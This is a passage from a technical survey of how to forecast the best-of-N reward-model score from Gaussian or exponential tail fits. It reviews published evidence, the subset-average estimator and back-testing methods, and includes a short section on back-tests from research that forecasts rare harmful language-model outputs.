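|forecast − V_N| ≤ c₂ [√(ln N × ln(1/δ)/m) + (1 − α/2)^N]

with probability at least 1 − δ. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on α, σ and the bound on the second moment, but not on m or N. The second term is the small error from the body of the distribution. For large N the bound is therefore of order √(ln N/m), so four times as many scored outputs halve it, while raising N from 100 to 10,000 increases it by only 41 per cent.

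The bound grows slowly with N, but the actual error can grow faster at practical sizes. In the table, the standard error more than doubles between V_100 and V_10,000. At N = 100, much of the forecast comes from the tail mean, which even a small sample measures fairly well. As N grows, the forecast depends more on the standard deviation.

The theorem assumes that the outputs are independent and that the top α of the scores is exactly Gaussian, including the tail-mass condition. Without those assumptions, part of the error does not shrink with m. For example, the exponential tail from the earlier comparison of four tails has the same threshold and mean excess as a standard normal. Even with unlimited data from that tail, Algorithm 1 would forecast V_1000 as 3.47 instead of 3.74, and V_10,000 as 4.17 instead of 4.83.

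At m = 50, both are smaller than the sampling errors of 0.83 and 1.11, so sampling error is a bigger problem than the choice between these two tails. By m = 1,000, both are larger than the sampling error. An analyst with 50 scores therefore gains more from additional outputs than from a better tail model, and the reverse is true for an analyst with several thousand.

The constants also matter. One step of the proof must ensure that the empirical threshold lies inside the Gaussian region, which requires m to be at least 4 ln(1/δ)/(κ²τ²). Here κ is a lower bound on the density near the threshold, not the kurtosis, and τ is the distance between the thresholds for the top α/2 and the top α. With α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, m must be at least about 7,500 outputs.

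The margin in Algorithm 1 usually works in samples far smaller than the proof requires. With 50 outputs, there is a 98 per cent probability that the five highest scores all lie in the true top 20 per cent. With 20 outputs, there is a 93 per cent probability that the two highest do. However, the theorem does not quantify the forecast error in samples this small.

### The published choice of m

In their search experiments, Li and colleagues set m to about (ln N)³/5, rounded to a multiple of five, and spend roughly half the budget of N outputs on estimation. Each fit uses the top tenth of the m scores. The last column applies the approximation above to V_N at each budget:

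| Total budget, N | Beginnings compared | Scores per beginning, m | Tail scores in each fit | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 0.8σ |
| 300 | 4 | 35 | 4 | 0.75σ |
| 500 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 0.74σ |
| 1,000 | 8 | 65 | 7 | 0.70σ |

The first row gives little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. With two tail scores, the standard deviation (again dividing by the number of scores) is half the gap between them, which on average is only about half the true standard deviation.

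The standard error barely improves down the table, because the forecast extends further out as m grows. In theory the error approaches zero under this rule, since m grows faster than the square of ln N, but it does so extremely slowly. The budget would have to be about 22 billion before m reached the 2,700 outputs needed to tell a Gaussian tail from an exponential one.

None of these fits could show whether the tail it describes is Gaussian. del Castillo and colleagues leave out thresholds with fewer than 20 observations above them because, they say, such small samples contain no relevant information about the tail. They also note that a test on a small enough sample always accepts the hypothesis. Evidence for the Gaussian assumption has to come from larger pools of outputs.

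### Why a noisy forecast can still rank candidates

The search method only has to pick a good beginning from a handful, so it doesn't need an accurate value of V_N. Errors that affect all the candidates equally don't change the choice. If every fit underestimates σ by about the same proportion, the order changes little.

How much the remaining noise matters depends on how much the beginnings differ. Suppose the true V_1000 of eight beginnings varies with a standard deviation of 0.7σ, and the forecasts have independent normal errors with the same standard deviation. On average, the best of the eight is 1.0σ above the group mean, and the one with the highest forecast is 0.7σ above it. Choosing by forecast therefore achieves about 70 per cent of the possible gain over a random choice, even though the forecasts would be nearly useless for predicting a score. If the beginnings vary by only 0.2σ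 and the forecast errors stay the same, the share drops to 27 per cent, but a wrong choice then makes little difference.

Selection makes the forecast for the chosen beginning too high, by 0.7σ on average in the same example. Anyone who wants to know V_N for that beginning should estimate it again from new outputs.

A noisy tail forecast can also rank beginnings less accurately than a plain average. If all the beginnings have normal scores with the same σ, ordering them by V_N is the same as ordering them by μ. The mean of 65 scores estimates μ with a standard error of 0.12σ, compared with 0.70σ for the tail forecast. The tail forecast is therefore preferable only when the spreads differ. If two beginnings have the same μ but one has a σ that is 20 per cent larger, their V_1000 differs by 0.65 times the smaller σ, and ranking by the mean misses this difference. In the experiments of Li and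 colleagues, selecting by tail forecast beat selecting by mean, which suggests that the spreads differed.

Training can also tolerate noise, because averaging over a batch of prompts reduces the variance. In their follow-up paper, Li and colleagues use tail fits to decide how strongly each output should influence the language model. They prove that the resulting training signal for one prompt has a variance of order ln N/m and a bias of order √(ln N)/m. Averaging doesn't remove the bias, so they also construct a version that cancels the leading part of it, though the bounds for that version have larger constants.

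Tuning for a very large N made their results worse. A method tuned for N = 128 gained more than one tuned for N = 512, even when they evaluated both at N = 512. They attribute this to a trade-off between bias and variance in small samples. The fitting formulas are consistent with this explanation. When the fit uses the top quarter of the scores, a target of 512 puts about a third more weight on the tail standard deviation than a target of 128 does.

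Good rankings are weak evidence that the tail is Gaussian. If the top tenth were exponential, the forecast of V_1000 would be the tail mean plus 4.18 tail standard deviations, instead of the 3.61 used for a Gaussian tail. The two formulas would rank most sets of candidates in nearly the same order, although their forecasts could be far apart.

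## What has been found on real reward-model scores

Some published measurements of reward scores cover the upper tail of one score distribution, some cover the whole distribution, and some report only the gains from a method that assumes a Gaussian tail.

### Eleven partly written answers

When Li and colleagues proposed the Gaussian-tail assumption, they checked it on two partly written answers to one AIME 2024 problem. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, completed each answer 5,000 times, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the completions. Li and colleagues then fitted a normal curve to all the scores and a truncated normal to the top 20 per cent.

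| Partly written answer | R², all 5,000 scores | R², top 1,000 scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9851 | 0.9957 |
| Second | 0.9707 | 0.9989 |

The tail R² values should be compared with the 0.98 expected from an exponential tail, rather than with the whole-sample R². For 1,000 scores drawn from a truncated normal, the variances of the ranked scores imply an average R² of about 0.998. The second answer's R² of 0.9989 is therefore typical of a Gaussian tail and would be rare for an exponential one. The first answer's R² falls short of 1 by about twice the average amount for a truncated normal, which could be due to sampling noise or a slight departure from the normal curve.

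Li and colleagues plot the logarithm of the density, which is a parabola for a Gaussian and a straight line for an exponential. The upper tail follows the parabola closely in both cases. A likelihood comparison would have been more decisive, since 1,000 tail scores are enough to tell a Gaussian from an exponential almost every time.

For the other nine cases, which use the same two models, the reader has to judge the histograms mentioned earlier by eye. Those histograms can't show whether the last few scores in each tail are slightly too far apart, which matters most for V_10,000.

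Li and colleagues describe this evidence in their follow-up paper as covering several pairs of language model and reward model, but all eleven distributions plotted in the first paper come from a single pair.

These distributions are also for partly written answers. The scores for a whole prompt are a mixture over all the beginnings the language model might write. If every beginning has normal scores with the same σ, and the values of μ are normally distributed, the mixture is normal too. Li and colleagues use this case in a worked example. If σ differs between beginnings, the prompt's upper tail is heavier than a normal curve fitted lower down would predict, so it may not be Gaussian even when the tail for every beginning is.

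### Four prompts with skewed scores

Aouad and colleagues looked at four whole prompts, which they picked without seeing the scores. Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated 8,192 answers to each, and a much larger reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, scored them. The prompts are about scrolling in the scripting tool AutoHotkey, an agent for modal logic, topics for motivational stories, and questions from a railway recruitment exam.

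All four distributions are skewed left, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. A normal distribution has skewness 0, and the sampling error with 8,192 scores is about 0.03, so none of the four is normal. The motivational-story prompt has the strongest skew and an excess kurtosis of 1.19, so its extreme scores are more common than in a normal distribution with the same variance.

These figures rule out forecasting the top scores from the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. For the motivational-story prompt, the Cornish–Fisher expansion, a standard correction for skewness and kurtosis, estimates that one output in 1,000 scores more than about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.1 for a normal distribution. The correction is rough that far from the mean, but a forecast from the overall mean and standard deviation would clearly be too high.

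The figures are much weaker evidence about the upper tail, because a long lower tail alone can produce negative skewness and high kurtosis. Such a tail can also explain the departures that Aouad and colleagues note at the ends of their whole-sample Q–Q plots. The same 8,192 scores per prompt would allow a proper tail test, since the top tenth contains over 800 scores.

Their main result is a scaling law, derived by treating rewards as independent normal draws. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by the large reward model. Each small model then picked the best of N answers, with N up to 8,192, and they recorded the highest average gain across all values of N, as measured by the large model. The theory predicts that this gain grows like √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. The fit is very good, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward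 model and at least 0.947 in all ten settings.

This does not by itself show that rewards are Gaussian, because a formula for exponential tails fits similar data well. The maximum grows like √(ln M) for a normal distribution and like ln M for exponential tails, but the two formulas give almost the same curve between M = 600 and M = 300,000. A straight-line fit of one to the other has an R² of about 0.998. Aouad and colleagues also tested ln M, which has an R² of 0.990 for the smallest reward model. Their paired tests found no significant difference between the formulas for that model, but favoured √(ln M) for the two larger ones when the labels were free of noise.

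Aouad and colleagues themselves point out that the law also fits well on rewards that are visibly not normal. That makes it useful in practice, but it also means a good fit is poor evidence that rewards are normal.

### Nine families fitted to correct and wrong answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* is the only one of these studies to report formal goodness-of-fit tests. Its data set has 10,000 outputs per problem. Yano and colleagues took answers to problems from the MATH collection by Pythia-12B, an older language model, and separated the correct ones from the wrong ones. They then fitted nine families of distributions to each group by maximum likelihood: normal, Student's t, skew normal, skew t, generalized normal, logistic, Laplace, Johnson SU and Gumbel.

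Every fit uses all the scores in a group, so none of the tests examines the upper tail on its own. For four of the six reward models, the table gives the share of problems on which each distribution family passed the Anderson–Darling test for wrong answers.

| Reward model | Normal | Logistic | Skew normal | Johnson SU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama-8B | 45% | 34% | 67% | 62% |
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 13% | 43% | 40% |
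| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 20% | 9% | 55% | 47% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 9% | 2% | 41% | 41% |

If wrong answers had normally distributed scores, a correctly calibrated test at the 5 per cent level would pass the normal curve on about 95 per cent of problems. For wrong answers, the curve passes on fewer than half of problems with every reward model in the table. It does somewhat better for correct answers in some cases. With Skywork Qwen3-8B, it passes on 41 per cent of problems for correct answers, compared with 9 per cent for wrong answers. If the tests used standard critical values even though the curve's parameters were fitted to the data, these pass rates are too high.

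Each test probably used far fewer than 10,000 scores. AIC is roughly −2 times the number of scores times their average log-likelihood. For wrong answers scored by Skywork Qwen3-1.7B, the reported AIC is about 1,600 and the average log-likelihood is −2.6, which implies about 300 scores per fit. The same calculation gives about 180 for correct answers. The top tenth of 300 scores is only 30 scores, and a test on the whole group gives them little weight.

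The skew normal and the Johnson SU, the two best columns of the table, pass on nearly the same share of problems even though their far tails are very different, which illustrates how little these tests constrain the tail. The skew normal has the density 2φ(x)Φ(ax), where a sets the direction and strength of the skew. When a is positive, Φ(ax) approaches 1 at high scores and the density approaches 2φ(x). The upper tail then has the shape of a normal tail with twice the mass, so the shape part of the Gaussian-tail assumption nearly holds but the tail-mass condition fails. The Johnson SU is a normal variable put through a stretching function, and its far tail falls off like that of a log-normal, more slowly than any exponential. It can also come very close to a normal curve, so a pass doesn't show that the tail is heavy.

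The logistic distribution passes the test less often than the normal with all four reward models. Since the logistic has exponential tails on both sides, this is evidence against exponential tails. The evidence is weak because both distributions are symmetric, and the difference may come from the lower tail or the middle of the scores.

AIC and BIC add almost no information because of the rounding mentioned earlier. The rounding would hide a difference of 0.03 in the average log-likelihood, which amounts to 18 AIC points over 300 scores.

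Yano and colleagues conclude that distributions covered by extreme-value theory describe real scores reasonably well. That is enough for their model of competition between correct and wrong answers, but it is much weaker than claiming that the tail is Gaussian, because extreme-value theory covers almost any standard continuous distribution.

Results from one language model may not carry over to another. In their summary statistics, Skywork Qwen3-8B's scores for wrong MATH answers have a skewness of −0.89 when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers and +0.30 when Pythia-12B did. The longer tail moves from the bottom to the top, even though the reward model and the problem collection are the same.

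### Light tails under ordinary sampling

In an older study, Kwa and colleagues (2024) tested only whether reward scores have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia-1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat.

The Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for the Llama texts also looked roughly normal, apart from a left skew, and their Hill estimates did not stabilize, as a power law's would. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. They were skewed right, with heavier tails than a normal distribution, and one point stood out on the exponential plot. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 among the highest scores but fluctuated elsewhere. A value of 0.20 would correspond to a power law with exponent 5, but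 the Hill estimate depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the scores are consistent with light tails. Their definition of a light tail includes exponential tails, so this conclusion does not distinguish a Gaussian tail from an exponential one, which is the distinction that matters most for V_10,000. The Llama texts also started from different random tokens, so the 16,000 scores come from many starting points rather than a single prompt.

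Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that common open-source reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on, but they offer this as background and did not test it across models. In their main experiments, they deliberately made the tails heavy by raising the absolute value of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. The collapses in quality in those experiments are therefore evidence about the effects of heavy tails, not about how often reward models have them.

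Zhou's toxicity scores also had light tails on the scale before the final sigmoid. The range of fitted shape parameters included the values expected from both a normal and an exponential tail.

Scores that are light-tailed in a sample may not stay light-tailed under strong optimisation. A sample of 16,000 texts contains almost nothing that the language model writes less often than once in 16,000 attempts. Training towards high scores can make such outputs common, and the sample doesn't show what they would score. Kwa and colleagues looked beyond the sample by searching directly for high-scoring strings. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and Llama would write it with a probability of around e^−1340. Their search found no enormous scores, but Zhang and colleagues report heavy-tailed scores when they attacked a reward model directly, so Kwa and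 colleagues' result is not general.

### Gains from tail-guided search

The remaining evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues tested their search method with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 40 problems from the AMC 2023 competition and 30 each from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. They added up the highest score found for each problem, and by this measure the search beat ordinary best-of-N at every budget they tried.

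The size of the gain is less certain, because the paper's totals for AIME 2024 contradict each other. With 1,000 outputs, the smaller model reaches 120.2 by search and 92.9 by best-of-N, a difference of 0.9 points per problem. Elsewhere the paper gives 133.9 for the same search with only 500 outputs. For the larger model, it gives best-of-N totals of both 247.1 and 337.9. A separate set of tests on the smaller model is consistent with the 120.2 and 92.9 totals. In those tests, search reached 59.5 with 300 outputs and 91.2 with 500, while best-of-N reached 36.9 with 300.

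In the most informative of these tests, choosing the beginning with the highest mean score gave a total of 61.5 at 500 outputs, compared with 91.2 when choosing by the tail forecast.

This advantage is weak evidence for a Gaussian tail, because an exponential forecast would rank most beginnings in nearly the same order and so reach nearly the same total.

Some of the gain doesn't depend on tail shape. Li and colleagues prove that their search beats best-of-N even when all beginnings have the same σ, because it spends the rest of the budget on a beginning with a high μ. None of the experiments tests a forecast of V_N against the best scores that N outputs actually reached.

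### Gains from tail-guided training

In their follow-up paper, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on UltraFeedback instructions, fitting a tail to the top quarter of the m scores for each prompt. The table shows how much higher the best-of-N score was on 250 new prompts than with GRPO, a common training method that favours outputs scoring above their group's average.

| Scores per prompt, m | Tail scores per fit | Gain at N = 128 | At N = 256 | At N = 512 |
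|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 8 | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| 64 | 16 | 1.57 | 1.48 | 1.52 |

These gains are substantial, given that doubling N from 256 to 512 adds only about one point for the GRPO models. A separate language-model judge also picked the new method's best-of-128 answers over GRPO's on 61 per cent of prompts for m = 64.

The whole distribution moved up relative to GRPO, not just the upper tail. At m = 64, a single output from the new model scores 1.71 points more on average, slightly more than the gain at N = 256. A fairer comparison is with a version of GRPO that also divides by the group's standard deviation. Against that version, the gain is 0.13 for a single output and 0.54 at N = 256, as expected from a method that puts more weight on top scores.

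As noted earlier, a very large target N made the results worse, and the next table gives the figures. The weight is the number of tail standard deviations the method adds to the tail mean. All three rows use m = 64.

| Target N | Weight on the tail standard deviation | Gain at N = 128 | At N = 256 | At N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.7 | 1.57 | 1.48 | 1.52 |
| 256 | 3.2 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
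| 512 | 3.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

A model trained for best-of-512 gains less than a third as much at N = 512 as one trained for best-of-128.

The Gaussian assumption enters the training rule only through the weight on the tail standard deviation. With a target of 128, an exponential tail gives a weight of 3.0, the same weight a Gaussian tail gives with a target of about 210. Assuming an exponential tail therefore has the same effect on training as raising the target, so the experiment can't separate the two. Judging by the table, the exponential version would probably have done worse even if the scores had exponential tails.

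### How fast the best score rises

The follow-up paper's tables of best-of-N scores give better evidence about tail shape. Each time N doubles, the expected best score rises by the same amount if the tail is exponential, whereas with a Gaussian tail it rises by σ times the increase in E(N), which shrinks with every doubling.

If each prompt has a Gaussian tail with its own μ and σ, averaging over prompts doesn't change the rate at which the gains shrink, because the average gain is the average σ times the same increase in E(N). The table applies this to the models trained with GRPO, in four settings with 250 prompts each. HH-helpful is a set of prompts from helpful dialogues collected by Anthropic.

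| Prompts, language model, reward model | N from 16 to 32 | 32 to 64 | 64 to 128 | 128 to 256 | Last gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-1B, Skywork Llama-8B | 1.41 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.80 |
| HH-helpful, Llama-3.2-1B, Skywork Llama-8B | 1.60 | 1.49 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 0.78 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-1B, Skywork Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B, Skywork Llama-8B | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
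| Gaussian tail with σ = 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.76 |

An exponential tail would give a ratio of about 1. The N = 256 figure comes from one batch per prompt, so each ratio has a sampling error of roughly 0.04. All four ratios are within about one sampling error of the Gaussian value and far from the exponential value.

This is the broadest support for a Gaussian upper tail in any of these studies, since it covers two language models, two reward models and two sets of prompts. But heavier tails on some prompts could be cancelling lighter tails on others, and N = 256 reaches only as far as the top 0.4 per cent of outputs. At smaller N the gains don't fit a Gaussian, and they deviate in the direction expected if the body of the distribution is left-skewed. In the first setting, the gain from N = 1 to N = 2 implies a σ of 5.9, while the gains between 32 and 128 imply about 4.5.

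After training with the tail-based method, the ratios in the same four settings are lower, at 0.73, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59. The first two are still compatible with a Gaussian tail. The last, for Qwen3-4B, is not. Its gains are 1.28, 1.10, 0.92 and 0.76, whereas a Gaussian tail starting from 1.28 would add 0.98 at the final doubling. Its scores seem to be approaching a ceiling, so a Gaussian forecast fitted lower in the tail would be too high. The method's theory assumes a Gaussian tail at every stage of training, but in this setting the training itself seems to have made the tail less Gaussian.

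## Back-testing the forecast and deciding what to report

A back-test forecasts V_N from small samples and compares the forecasts with the value in a much larger sample. It checks the number people will use, and it tests the tail shape, the tail-mass condition and the fitting method together.

### Running a back-test

1. Choose prompts at random, perhaps 100, from those the system will serve.
2. Score a pool of M outputs for each prompt, for example 5,000.
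3. Draw many random subsamples of m scores from each pool, where m is the sample size planned for real use.
4. Forecast V_N from each subsample, for several values of N.
5. Compute V_N from the pool and subtract it from each forecast.

In step 5, V_N should be computed only from the M − m scores outside the subsample. Including the subsample hardly matters when m = 50, but when m = 1,000 a fifth of the pool would be on both sides of the comparison, and the forecasts would look too accurate.

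Suitable pools of scored outputs already exist. Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 outputs for each of 128 prompts. Jacobson and colleagues used 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set, with 100 prompts in each and 960 scores per prompt.

### Computing V_N from the pool

The subset-average estimator takes the highest score in every possible group of N from the pool and averages them. Nobody has to list the groups. Sort the scores upwards as r₍₁₎, …, r₍M₎ and compute

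V_N ≈ Σ r₍ᵢ₎ × C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where i runs from N to M and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score at rank i is the highest in a group when the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 scores below it, which gives the numerator. Each group is a set of N independent outputs, so the estimator is unbiased. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) credits this approach to a 2021 paper by Nakano and colleagues, and notes that drawing fresh outputs for every N would be wasteful.

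The binomial coefficients overflow ordinary computer arithmetic, so *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) cancels their common factors first. A simple way is to give the top score the weight N/M, then work downwards, multiplying the weight at rank i by (i − N)/(i − 1) to get the weight at rank i − 1.

For the invented data, with M = 200 and N = 100, the weights are 0.5, 0.251, 0.126, 0.062 and so on. They shrink so fast that the twenty listed scores are enough to estimate V_100, and the estimate is 20.4. The Gaussian forecast is 9.98 + 4.01 × 2.51, or 20.0.

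Half of that estimate comes from the score of 21.9. As N approaches M, the top few scores receive nearly all the weight, and at N = M the estimator is just the highest score in the pool. It is still unbiased, but as noisy as an estimate from a single batch. The table gives approximate standard errors for a pool of 5,000 normally distributed scores.

| N | Weight on the highest score | Standard error of V_N |
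|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 0.06σ |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.15σ |
| 2,500 | 50% | 0.22σ |
| 5,000 | 100% | 0.32σ |

These errors are only slightly smaller than those from splitting the pool into M/N separate batches and averaging their highest scores, because reusing the same scores in many groups adds little information about the extreme tail. For a single prompt, a pool at least five times as large as N is a reasonable minimum. Averaging over many prompts allows a larger N, so Aouad and colleagues could use values up to the full 8,192.

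Tied scores need no special treatment here, because it doesn't matter which of two equal scores counts as the maximum. Ties do matter if the analyst uses the same weights to average another quantity, such as the correctness of the selected output. In that case, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives every output in a tied group the group's average for that quantity.

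### Bias, spread and coverage

The back-test should divide each error by a measure of that prompt's spread, such as the σ fitted to its whole pool, before combining errors across prompts. It should report the results separately for each N.

Bias is the average error. If it grows steadily with N, the assumed tail is probably wrong. For example, if the tail is exponential, Algorithm 1's shortfall grows from 0.03 standard deviations at N = 100 to the 0.27 calculated earlier at N = 1,000. A back-test on 100 prompts can easily detect a bias of 0.27, because averaging over the prompts reduces the error from the pools to about 0.02 standard deviations. The back-test is therefore far more sensitive than any test on one prompt's small sample.

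The fitting method causes some bias. With twenty tail scores, Algorithm 1 underestimates V_1000 by about 0.07σ even when the tail is Gaussian. Running the same back-test on simulated normal pools shows how much bias to expect from the fitting method.

Spread is the standard deviation of the errors across subsamples. It shows how far a single forecast is likely to be from V_N, and it can be large even when the bias is zero.

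Coverage is the share of forecast intervals that contain the pool's V_N. If 90 per cent intervals are correct, they should contain it on roughly 84 to 96 of 100 prompts. Drawing thousands of subsamples from the same few pools does not narrow that range, because the subsamples share the same prompts. *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026), which evaluates best-of-N with a noisy judge, therefore computes uncertainty with the whole prompt as the unit. Jacobson and colleagues reported no error bars because error bars are hard to compute correctly for draws without replacement. Resampling whole prompts, each with its pool, is a practical way to get them.

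An interval for V_N is narrower than an interval for the best score in the next batch, because that score also varies around V_N. For the invented data, the approximate 90 per cent interval is 23.0 ± 2.7 for V_1000 and 23.0 ± 3.6 for the best of the next 1,000 outputs.

A back-test can also measure the loss caused by forecast errors. Jacobson and colleagues draw a first batch of outputs, estimate where its best score ranks in the full distribution, and then decide whether to draw a second batch. Their curve, an exponential fitted to the exponentiated scores above the median, ranked the best score too high, so using it directly would have stopped the sampling too often. They corrected the estimate with a regression trained on other prompts that had large pools. When waiting time was not penalized, the corrected rule matched best-of-40 with 10.1 per cent fewer outputs. Using the true ranks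 from the pool would have reduced the number of outputs by 25.0 per cent, so estimation error eliminated more than half of the possible reduction.

### Back-tests of rare-behaviour forecasts

The largest back-tests of this kind come from research on rare harmful behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst result among tens of thousands of queries by testing only 100 to 1,000. For each query they measured p, the probability that the model produces a given harmful output, and converted it to the score −log(−log p). The highest score among n queries corresponds to the best reward score among N outputs.

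The back-test compared two forecasts. One fits a straight line to the logarithm of the survival probability at the ten highest scores, which assumes an exponential tail. The other fits a normal distribution to all the scores and computes its expected maximum. The test used 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, divided into non-overlapping sets. Each set had one part for making the forecast and another, with 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for checking it.

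| Forecast | Average error in the highest p | Share of forecasts that were too low |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential tail | 1.7 powers of ten | 34% |
| Normal fit to all scores | 2.4 powers of ten | 72% |

The last column should be compared with 63 per cent for the exponential method and about 43 per cent for the normal fit, not with 50 per cent as Jones and colleagues do. The exponential method forecasts the level that one query in n exceeds. The actual maximum is above that level 63 per cent of the time, so even a perfect forecast would be too low that often. The normal fit forecasts the expected maximum, which the actual maximum exceeds about 43 per cent of the time. The exponential method therefore overestimates more, and the normal fit underestimates more, than a comparison with 50 per cent suggests. Comparing forecasts of V_N with the subset average, rather than with a single maximum, avoids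 the problem.

The poor result for the normal fit is weak evidence against Algorithm 1, because that fit used the whole sample instead of the upper tail. These scores also measure probabilities of harmful outputs across many queries, not the rewards for outputs to one prompt. But the same test design can be used for reward scores, with separate data for forecasting and checking and results for several sample sizes.

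Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing harmful queries on a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast identified the better model in 63 per cent of 223 settings, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the more common winner. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

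Later work extrapolates less and samples the tail more efficiently. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations so that it produces harmful outputs more often, then weight each output by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates from 1,000 outputs generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary outputs. They also used 30 per cent of 7,725 queries to predict the worst risk among the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were close. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues' because the second set was only 2.3 times as large. The queries were also paraphrases of 309 originals, so a random split would put versions of the same question on both sides.

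In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) work toward the tail in stages. They keep the prompts with the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, three stages reach events with a probability of one in 1,000. The estimates apply to an artificial distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

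### Pooling tail scores across prompts

A back-test needs thousands of outputs per prompt. An analyst with only 50 outputs for each of 100 prompts can still test the tail shape by combining evidence across prompts. The top tenth of each prompt's scores adds up to 500 scores in total, more than the roughly 270 needed to tell a Gaussian tail from an exponential one, although fitting each prompt separately uses up some of that information.

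Combining raw scores from different prompts would give the wrong answer. Suppose every prompt has normal scores with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for 90 per cent of prompts and 3 for the rest. In the combined scores, one in 10 exceeds 1.43, one in 100 exceeds 3.85 and one in 1,000 exceeds 6.98. The gaps between these thresholds grow, as they do for a power law, even though each prompt's scores are normal. If the variances instead follow an exponential distribution across prompts, the combined scores follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails. Subtracting each prompt's mean does not help, because the spreads still differ.

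The solution is to put the tail scores on a common scale before combining them:

1. Fit each prompt separately and convert its tail scores to U values between 0 and 1, using the formula from the goodness-of-fit tests.
2. Combine the U values from all prompts and compute a statistic such as Anderson–Darling.
3. Obtain the p-value with the parametric bootstrap, simulating and refitting every prompt separately before combining the simulated U values.

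The refitting matters most when each prompt has few tail scores. An extreme case is two per prompt, as in the smallest searches by Li and colleagues. Two scores always lie one standard deviation either side of their mean, and Algorithm 1 matches that mean and standard deviation. With the threshold fixed at 1.28, the U values are therefore about 0.10 and 0.85 for every prompt. A standard test of uniformity on 200 such values would almost certainly reject the Gaussian tail. The bootstrap would reproduce the same two values each time, correctly showing that the data hold no information about the shape.

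Heavy tails on some prompts can still cancel light tails on others, so it is worth looking at the separate p-values too.

### Choosing how to use the forecast

For the invented data, the available estimates are:

| Method | V_100 | V_1000 | V_10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset average | 20.4 | none | none |
| Gaussian tail | 20.0 | 23.0 | 25.4 |
| Exponential tail | 20.6 | 25.0 | 29.4 |

If N is at most m, no tail model is necessary. The subset average is the natural choice when N is well below m. When N is closer to m, a fitted tail can reduce the noise, and the two tail models still give similar answers.

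For larger N, reporting only the Gaussian forecast is defensible if a back-test at that N, with the same two models and similar prompts, found little bias. Without such a test, it is more honest to report a range from the Gaussian to the exponential forecast. This range covers only uncertainty about the tail shape, so sampling error has to be added, and the true value could still lie above the range if the tail follows a power law.

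The range is most useful when it is stated in terms of the decision. In the invented sample, the best output scores 21.9, and the decision might be whether to draw 800 more. Under the Gaussian fit, those outputs would raise the best score by about 1.0 on average, with a 31 per cent chance of no improvement. Under the exponential fit, the average gain is 2.8 and the chance of no improvement is 10 per cent. If a gain of 0.5 is enough to justify drawing them, sampling is worthwhile under both fits. If it takes a gain of 2, sampling is worthwhile only under the exponential fit, so the decision depends on the choice of tail.

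Uncertainty about the current best score's percentile also raises the expected gain from more outputs. Jacobson and colleagues give a formula for this gain in percentile points. If the best score so far is at the 99th percentile, 100 more outputs raise the percentile by 0.37 points on average. If it is equally likely to be at the 98th or the 100th percentile, the expected gain is 0.57 points, although the average percentile is the same. A rule that uses only a single best estimate of the percentile will therefore stop too early.

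When the two tail models give different forecasts, the simplest solution is often to sample more outputs, which improve the fit and are also candidates for selection. An analyst can draw them in batches and stop when both models lead to the same decision. The stopping rule should use these forecasts and the compute needed for more sampling, and any final estimate of V_N should come from a fresh sample of fixed size.

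Kernel density estimation is another option. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) uses it to divide a budget of outputs among several prompts. In the main experiments, each group has five prompts and a budget of 120 outputs per prompt. The method generates 90 outputs for every prompt, estimates each prompt's score distribution, and gives the remaining 150 outputs to the prompts with the largest expected gains. On one set of prompts, it beat an equal division in at least 76 per cent of groups for every pair of language model and reward model. It also roughly matched an equal division that had a 20 per cent larger budget.

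The seriousness of Li and colleagues' objection about poor extrapolation depends on the width of the bumps. *AdaBoN* uses Scott's rule, which sets the width to the sample standard deviation divided by the fifth root of the sample size. For 90 scores, that is 0.41 standard deviations. If the scores are normal, the forecast therefore rises less than half as fast as it should once N is large enough.

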